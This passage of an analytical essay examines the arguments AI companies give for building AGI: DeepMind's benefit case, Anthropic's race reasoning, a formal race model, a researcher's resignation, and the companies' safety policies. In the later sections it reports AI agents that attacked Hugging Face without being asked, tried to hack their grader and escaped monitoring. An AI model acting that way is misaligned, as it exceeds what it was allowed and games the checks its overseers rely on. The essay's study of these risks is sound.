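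Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that some people at AI companies might reason this way. He is an AI-safety researcher himself, but he regards utilitarianism as an insider threat. In his example, voters decide to keep humans in control of AI. A utilitarian employee who thought this decision would deprive vast numbers of digital minds of happy lives might release an AI able to take over, accepting the risk of human extinction. Hendrycks doesn't want a small group to gamble with everyone's future, and thinks the government may eventually have to limit such people's influence.

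His evidence that many people hold these views is thin. He cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally better than people. Otherwise he relies mostly on personal and professional ties to effective altruism, and he allows that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. DeepMind's stated case doesn't use this reasoning, since every benefit Shah and colleagues list is a benefit to people.

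The formula still supports his main worry. A small change in how much someone values digital minds can turn a firm no into a yes at any level of risk, and outsiders can't see what value a developer assigns them, so companies have good reason to say whose welfare they are counting. Nobody knows whether digital minds matter, so this worry doesn't justify assuming that they don't.

### Useful AI without AGI

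The strongest challenge to DeepMind's argument is that people might get most of the benefits without AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed that companies build powerful AI tools but not systems that combine great intelligence, generality and autonomy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued the same year that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal and choose more specific goals.

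If specialised AI raises the value of life from *v* to *n*, the acceptable risk of AGI falls to 1 − *n*/*V*. In the earlier example, AGI made life 25 per cent better and justified a risk of up to 20 per cent. If specialised systems could provide half of that improvement, the limit would be 10 per cent, and if they could provide four-fifths, it would be 4 per cent.

DeepMind's own record supports the alternative, because it includes specialised systems that could not run a company or deceive their owners. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and another system found the crystals. Shah and colleagues also describe AI predictions about genetic mutations that help researchers study cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell anaemia and cancer.

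The builders' best answer is that such tools work only where somebody has already defined the problem and collected the data. A scientist still has to decide which protein matters, design the experiment and notice when the result is strange. Shah and colleagues expect AGI to do all of that across many fields, and they point out that AI development has been moving from specialised systems towards general ones. Clark gave more recent evidence that lends this some support, reporting in the same issue in which he discussed Bostrom that AI systems were solving frontier mathematical proofs. However, success in mathematics may make these systems look more useful than they would be in medicine, because a proof can be checked without testing on patients, while a drug discovered by AI would still have to go through trials.

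Specialised systems aren't always safe, either. Bostrom warns that they could help people make new biological weapons, and that a long pause before AGI would prolong that danger. Developers could also find it hard to keep a tool from becoming an AGI, since a research assistant becomes more useful each time they let it do more by itself.

How much specialised tools weaken the case for AGI depends on which benefits people want most. These tools could plausibly provide much of the better teaching, new materials and new medicines that DeepMind describes. They would have to do far more to match a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Even if they doubled the 40 years people have left, AGI would still be worth a risk of up to 94 per cent under Bostrom's simple model.

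But specialised medicine could greatly reduce the number of people who die waiting for AGI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years and without AGI, medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. They might then choose to wait 50 years for AGI, and fewer people would die in that time than in ten years of waiting today. He doubts that such treatments will arrive soon. Still, anyone who wants AGI mainly to live longer has a reason to pursue them first.

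## Anthropic: building because others will

Anthropic's argument for building AGI depends on others building it anyway, whereas DeepMind's could apply even if nobody else were trying to. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, and they weren't "confident it will go well". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, calls the decision to build such a technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies building the most capable models than leave that to developers who care less about safety.

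Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the frontier can invent safety methods that other companies adopt, publish detailed analyses of the dangers, and press for suitable laws. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It differs from MIRI's plan for many years, which was to rush to build a safe AI before somebody built an unsafe one.

The argument combines four claims: powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, it will be less dangerous if a careful company leads, safety researchers need to study the strongest models, and a careful company that succeeds can improve its rivals' habits and the law. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might get an excellent law passed and still have hastened the technology the law was meant to control.

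### When joining a race makes it safer

Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to start building AGI. Let *q* be the chance that entering puts it in the lead, and *s* the amount by which the risk of catastrophe then falls because it leads instead of someone more careless. Let *a* be the risk it adds by making everybody hurry. Entering lowers the overall risk only if

*q* × *s* > *a*.

If the company has a 20 per cent chance of leading and would then cut the risk by 10 percentage points, entering cuts the risk by 2 points on average. The company should enter if the extra hurry adds 1 point of risk and stay out if it adds 3. Nobody can measure these quantities nearly that precisely, so two people who are equally afraid of AI can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

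Amodei would add another term, because he thinks a careful company improves its rivals even when it isn't ahead. If that influence removes a further 2 points of risk, entering is worthwhile even when the hurry adds 3 points. As evidence, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he doesn't name the practices. Companies will copy easy practices more readily than ones that slow them down, and they can also copy a successful competitor's speed.

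In *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the company's 2023 statement unpersuasive because it didn't discuss how Anthropic would affect other companies or mention that founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to accelerate. In his later essay, Amodei addresses the first complaint and admits to a "real tension". Leading helps Anthropic pull other companies upward, but it also speeds up the whole field, so whatever raises *q* tends to raise *a*.

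Anthropic has since done very well on *q*. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a potential market that the company put at $30 trillion. The important question now is how much safer its lead makes everyone.

That depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that the company looks great if alignment mainly requires competence and real concern about safety, but that things look grim for everyone if it requires much more. If even the most careful company would fail, *s* is close to zero and almost any acceleration makes entry a mistake. If alignment is easy, *s* is also small, because there is little risk to remove. Anthropic's bet makes most sense between those extremes, where careless developers would probably cause a catastrophe and careful ones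 probably wouldn't.

### How rivals limit a leader's caution

The formula treats *s* as a fixed number, but a company under pressure may become less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precautions, *x*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *x*.

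A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *x*. To overtake, it would have to cut its precautions to just below *x* − *d*, and could then expect about that much. It will accept defeat as long as

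(1 − *e*) × *x* ≥ *x* − *d*, which means *x* ≤ *d*/*e*.

So the leader can take precautions only up to *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40 per cent.

Adding teams makes this worse because it tends to shrink the lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. At an enmity of 1, the average risk therefore rises from 67 to 75 per cent. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a new company could make the leader less careful without taking the lead.

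The model assumes that every team has the same attitude to winning, whereas Anthropic says that it cares more about safety than its rivals do. A company like that could make the race safer if it were in second place and not intent on winning, since the leader would have less reason to fear being overtaken. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. Such paranoia corresponds to a high value of *e* in the model.

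### Each company's reason is the others

OpenAI's founders had used a similar argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) By 2021 OpenAI was one of the rivals that worried Anthropic's founders. Each company may have been right that the others would continue. But they can't all be the most careful, so at least some must have overestimated *s*.

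The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each of whom has a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every villager. No villager notices what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An AI company that makes the race only slightly faster is in much the same position.

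"Someone else will do it" is a different excuse, because it means the harm would happen anyway. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he took the excuse seriously when a replacement was waiting, but he thought people overlooked side effects, such as encouraging others by their example. The excuse is also stronger for an employee than for a founder. If a researcher turns down a job at Anthropic, the company will hire someone else. But when Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, they added another company trying to build powerful AI, since OpenAI carried on without them.

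### Was it coming anyway?

The answer matters a lot even if AGI is almost inevitable. Suppose that AGI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that without the careful company there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody would build it. If the company's entry makes AGI certain, it raises the overall risk from 18 to 20 per cent. That increase cancels the whole benefit in the first example above, before counting any effect on speed.

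Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the best-known argument against inevitability in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She points out that people often slow down or avoid valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Hardly any countries pursue genetic modification of humans, even though it might give them an advantage and those holding back never explicitly agreed to do so. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

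Progress can be slow even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think and that people make real choices about technology.

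Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that could have been pursued. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that historians probably undercount such decisions, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. But lists of successful restraint leave out the failures. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and within 20 years they were bombing cities from aeroplanes.

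Several of Grace's examples are also delays, since penicillin eventually arrived and strep A vaccine trials resumed. Among her cases, nuclear weapons come closest to AGI in military importance and fracking in commercial appeal, and the world has a lot of both. Genetic modification of people is a better example of lasting restraint, but a government would have to wait about 20 years for the modified children to grow up, while an AI company can start selling a new model within months. The record disproves the idea that people always build whatever is useful, but it doesn't show whether they could give up something as profitable as AI.

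Grace answers the complaint about delays well by pointing out that people tend to treat any delay short of forever as worthless. She also sees a double standard in AI safety, where some people were ambitious enough to try to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a slowdown. MIRI's history supports her, since its leaders had barely tried the political route before they discovered that politicians would listen.

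She also argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers has no commercial value to them, so nobody has a fundamental economic incentive to build it. This argument depends on everyone agreeing about the danger. A founder who expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of enormous wealth still has a strong incentive to go ahead.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable* (2026), an excerpt from his book, that stopping the race to AGI is entirely possible but that business interests stand in the way. Karpf also thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. If they are right, Anthropic can't treat the race as something that happens independently of it, since it is now one of the largest of those interests.

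Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but how far anyone can rely on that depends partly on a safety policy the company has revised several times. Only the first reason is about what others will do, and it is a weak reason for founding Anthropic in particular. In 2021 Google and OpenAI were already ahead of any Chinese company, so the United States didn't need a third competitor to lead. The other two reasons are versions of DeepMind's argument. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

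Anthropic's view of what is feasible has also changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, and proposed agreements first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Cremer and Kemp's question about selective slowing also applies here. Inspectors who could check that a Chinese laboratory was improving its models slowly could probably also check that it had stopped. Amodei can rightly reply that a slowdown requires less of each country and so is easier to negotiate, but anyone who thinks that negotiation can succeed no longer believes that rivals will race ahead whatever anyone does.

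Companies can do a little by themselves. After AI models took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The pauses didn't last, and OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

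### Studying the strongest models

The claim about access doesn't depend on AGI being inevitable. Amodei thinks it made little sense to call for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares working on their alignment to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks that another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

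Recent events partly support him. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program grading them. A researcher could hardly have discovered this behaviour in a chatbot from 2023, so studying weak systems can mislead people about strong ones.

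But if researchers still have an almost endless amount to learn from existing models, they don't yet need more powerful ones. The access argument is a good reason to study the best existing models, but not to train their successors quickly. Researchers also don't have to build a model to study it. Amodei has promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with them. If that works, outsiders could find out whether Claude is deceptive without helping to sell it. The access argument was stronger when Anthropic started, because outsiders had much less access.

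People who work inside AI companies face the problem of capability spillover. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. Ellen adds that a reputation for safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers and win over customers, and that managers can move safety staff to commercial work.

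The clearest example began as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, published a way of training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two results is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training did more to make a model useful than making it a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

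Few people would want that method undone, because a model that does what its user asks is usually safer as well as more useful. But it is hard to say that the method gained time for safety work. A company that develops such a method should count its effect on the race as part of *a*, even if the research team aimed only at safety.

It is also easy to mistake capability for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, combined each language model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, then measured how closely results on safety tests tracked that score across many models. Many safety tests tracked it closely, including tests of ethical knowledge and of resistance to common misconceptions, while some others, such as tests of bias, tracked it much less. A company could therefore report better safety results just by training a bigger model.

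That study measured models, not the effects of anyone's research, so it doesn't show that safety research makes models more powerful. But it is a reason to doubt a claim that Nolan reports from executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They say there is no inherent conflict because more powerful models seem better at following their users' intentions most of the time, though they acknowledge that the failures can be more severe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would surely have scored higher than a 2023 chatbot on a test of ethical knowledge.

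Spillover may be getting harder to avoid. Amodei writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. Safety researchers hope to use the same systems for alignment, but a model that can design and run good alignment experiments can probably also run experiments to make models more capable. Whether such a model reduces the risk will depend largely on which experiments its owner funds.

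A staff member at 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation, wrote in reply to Ellen that a job at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. The organisation argues that the line between safety and capability research is extremely fuzzy and that some kinds of faster progress might reduce risk, for instance by keeping less cautious projects out of the field. Ellen answered that the staff of every leading AI company could, and probably did, say the same about the others.

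### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on social media that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

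*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his post had 169 million views within five days, and attributes the attention mostly to the replies. In one reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. In the rest of the reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was doing its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

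Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that worry about extinction increases with seniority at AI companies. He said they carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour and had no reliable way to align them. His account is franker than the company's founding argument, which omits commercial pressure as a reason for building.

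These replies are directly relevant to *s*. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, its lead is valuable only if it finds one in time or holds back until it does. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His prediction is roughly what happens to the leader in the race model.

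Some people doubted the story. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as having worried about AI long before he joined the companies, and as having timed his exit with help from an organised network. The *Wall Street Journal* did publish an interview 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity, as whistleblowers often do. Planning might explain why so many people saw the post, but it can't explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with it while they still worked at Anthropic.

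Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but they differed on what to do. Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little unfair, because Anthropic had just committed to admitting outside evaluators, but it did keep building. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that leading AI developers talk as if they are begging the world to make them slow down, while their work keeps speeding up AI development.

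### Why colleagues stay

Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving the company. He says many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building and want to do what is right for the world. They feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

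This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety researchers build AGI simply because they want it. Benton points out that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. People can be both frightened of something and excited by it, but Benton's colleagues evidently don't see the danger as a minor obstacle to utopia.

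The replacement argument is fairly strong for a single employee. A reader who disagreed with Ellen suggested that whoever took the job instead would be less skilled and less motivated by safety, and that organisations gradually adopt the beliefs of the people in them. The same reader thought worried people might do even more good in capabilities jobs, where they would see more of what a company was doing and colleagues would find their warnings harder to dismiss. Coxon's resignation gives some support to this, since he trained models and wasn't on a safety team.

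The argument gets weaker when many people use it together. Anthropic can replace one safety researcher who leaves, but it probably couldn't replace several hundred of its best engineers if they left in the same month, and its progress would slow. Yet each of them can truthfully say that staying makes little difference, just as each of Glover's bandits can say that taking one bean makes little difference. Ellen makes this point about career advice, saying that if organisations like 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the jobs, a whole community might see a reason to restrict the work.

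An employee who leaves can also keep working on AI safety. Benton went to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. "This is technology that we are choosing to build," he wrote. He thinks that just holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, but that companies might currently break competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves. He wants them to disclose more about how quickly their models are improving. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information could make a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is just behind has more reason to cut corners. But their model doesn't include governments, and Benton wants the public to have this information so that governments will act.

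### Money and independence

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the same day, Williams (2026) argued that effective altruists were too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to stop the industry. He wanted "humanists" to lead instead. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) wrote that the sale had created billionaires and multimillionaires who belong to effective altruism or sympathise with it. Torres (2026) had predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale would send billions of dollars to the movement.

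The ties are older than the share sale. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million before his exchange collapsed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the field's main funder, where he had written about the danger of AI seizing power, to help design Claude's character.

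Before the sale, Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. At that price, a 0.01% stake would be worth $200 million, more than six times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. If employees give much of the money from their shares to AI safety, the groups that evaluate AI companies or campaign for stricter laws could come to depend on people whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price. Even an employee who plans to donate every share has a conflict of interest, because they still have a reason to want the price high.

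A donor can reduce the problem by selling the shares before donating the money. A foundation that holds government bonds has no financial reason to go easy on Anthropic, though its staff might still hesitate to offend their friends. Some criticism has also continued despite the ties. METR, which Benton was joining, has publicly questioned the methods behind a company risk report, and Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, regularly criticises the company.

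Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but since he accused both companies, it is hard to see how he expected to profit. Marks's remark about senior staff is more awkward for the critics, because senior employees usually own more shares, and if money were shaping their opinions, you might expect them to be the least worried about extinction. But people who believe AI could soon overpower humanity also believe it will soon be extremely powerful, and that prospect attracts investors.

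## OpenAI's charter and company safety policies: building only if it is beneficial

People building AGI often tell critics that they want it only if it will be beneficial, and that they would stop if it looked likely to end in disaster. A promise to develop or release something only if it passes a stated test is a conditional commitment. If the companies mean their promises, the charge that they want what they fear is much weaker, because they would be prepared to give AGI up. Outsiders can't see whether Sam Altman or Dario Amodei would stop, but they can read each company's written commitments, and by December 2026 some of the conditions in them had come true.

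The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them. AI companies instead go ahead until a test finds something dangerous, so a poor test, or no test at all, makes building more likely.

### The conditions as written

In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where geneticists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975, and drew up 23 principles. The organisers, the Future of Life Institute, kept only those that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, were among the signatories. The last principle is that superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and should benefit all of humanity. This is the closest any of the documents comes to "only if it is beneficial", but it doesn't specify how to test whether the condition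 is met or who would decide, so nobody could show that a signatory had broken it.

The companies were more specific in their own documents.

| Document | Trigger | Who judges | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | Models become more dangerous than current safeguards can handle | Anthropic's executives | Pause training until the safeguards catch up |
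| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Regular reviews of risk | Anthropic's executives, sometimes with outside reviewers | Publish reports; delay only in narrow circumstances |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous ability | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too |
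| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since 2024 | A model approaches a "critical capability level" | Google's internal governance bodies | Add safeguards before release; possibly put work on hold |

The companies test their models for particular dangers, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but none of the tests measures whether AGI would be beneficial. A model could pass them all and still put half the world out of work. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but it did not say that it would give up AGI if it came to expect something worse. So when builders tell critics that they would build AGI only if it is beneficial, they go further than anything the companies have put in writing.

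### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race, with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

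Few companies have promised to help a competitor win, but OpenAI's promise is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are to building AGI. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close "before we do". If OpenAI's leaders gave a rival a 60 per cent chance of success within two years and themselves 70 per cent, they could keep competing without breaking it. By autumn 2026 somebody could have argued that Anthropic met the description, since it presents itself as the careful company and Karpf thought it was winning the race, but OpenAI kept competing with it.

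For years OpenAI used the clause as evidence of its good intentions. Its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause along with a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the new text puts more emphasis on prosperity and on who shares in it. The 2018 charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear which document the company would follow.

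OpenAI has also rewritten its mission statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely", as Gioino (2026) found in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. This got a lot of attention, but it probably matters less than the missing promise to stop competing, which required OpenAI to do something it would otherwise never do. The 2024 mission, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, is just to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That goal already rules out an AGI that kills everyone, and the mission sentence in the 2018 charter didn't contain "safely" either.

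### Anthropic gives up its pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the containment levels of biology laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system would require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards couldn't keep up.

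Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in stages. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the range of disloyal insiders that its security had to withstand. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

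Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers goals that the company aspires to.

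This argument has some merit. The first policy was written before anyone knew what a dangerous model would look like, and a company that stopped because of a badly drafted rule might have helped nobody. Announcing the change was also better than keeping the rule and ignoring it. But critics had asked whether the company would stop even when stopping hurt it, and in 2026 Anthropic answered that competition had made the old promise unwise. Competition was always likely to be fierce by the time the models were dangerous, so a commitment to pause only when nobody is competing would hardly ever apply when a pause was needed.

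Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review. According to *TIME*, Anthropic also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The promise to delay depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they haven't said that it applies, though an outsider could argue that both conditions held by the autumn, given Anthropic's lead and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction.

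The reports are now the main thing an outsider can check. In May, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the February report and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case on automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also said the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it, which turned out to be the important case by November.

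### Conditions that depend on competitors

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is more concrete than its charter. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

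Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in a similar direction, covering more dangers than it did in 2024 but being less definite about how DeepMind will respond to them. In the first version, published in May 2024, DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold or take extra steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In the February 2025 version, a response plan "may" include a hold, and whether DeepMind adopts the safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. That version also added the danger of an AI deliberately undermining human control, which the first version had barely covered. In September 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation and extended its reviews to some models used only inside the company.

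All three companies have thus allowed for the possibility that careless rivals would make these companies' precautions pointless. This is reasonable for each company individually, but together their policies mean that the first to drop a safeguard gives the others permission to do the same.

### Delays of weeks

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a written condition slowing development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI considers a model Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company acted before it was sure, as a cautious rule should require.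 But the delay was short. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that by 11 September Astra was on sale and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI's other pauses followed accidents. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it hadn't been monitoring it. The rules missed the most dangerous behaviour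 because they depended on somebody first recognising that the model was dangerous.

On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally also becomes riskier as the models improve. Ten days later, it began training its next, more powerful model, although this may not have been the run it had put on hold.

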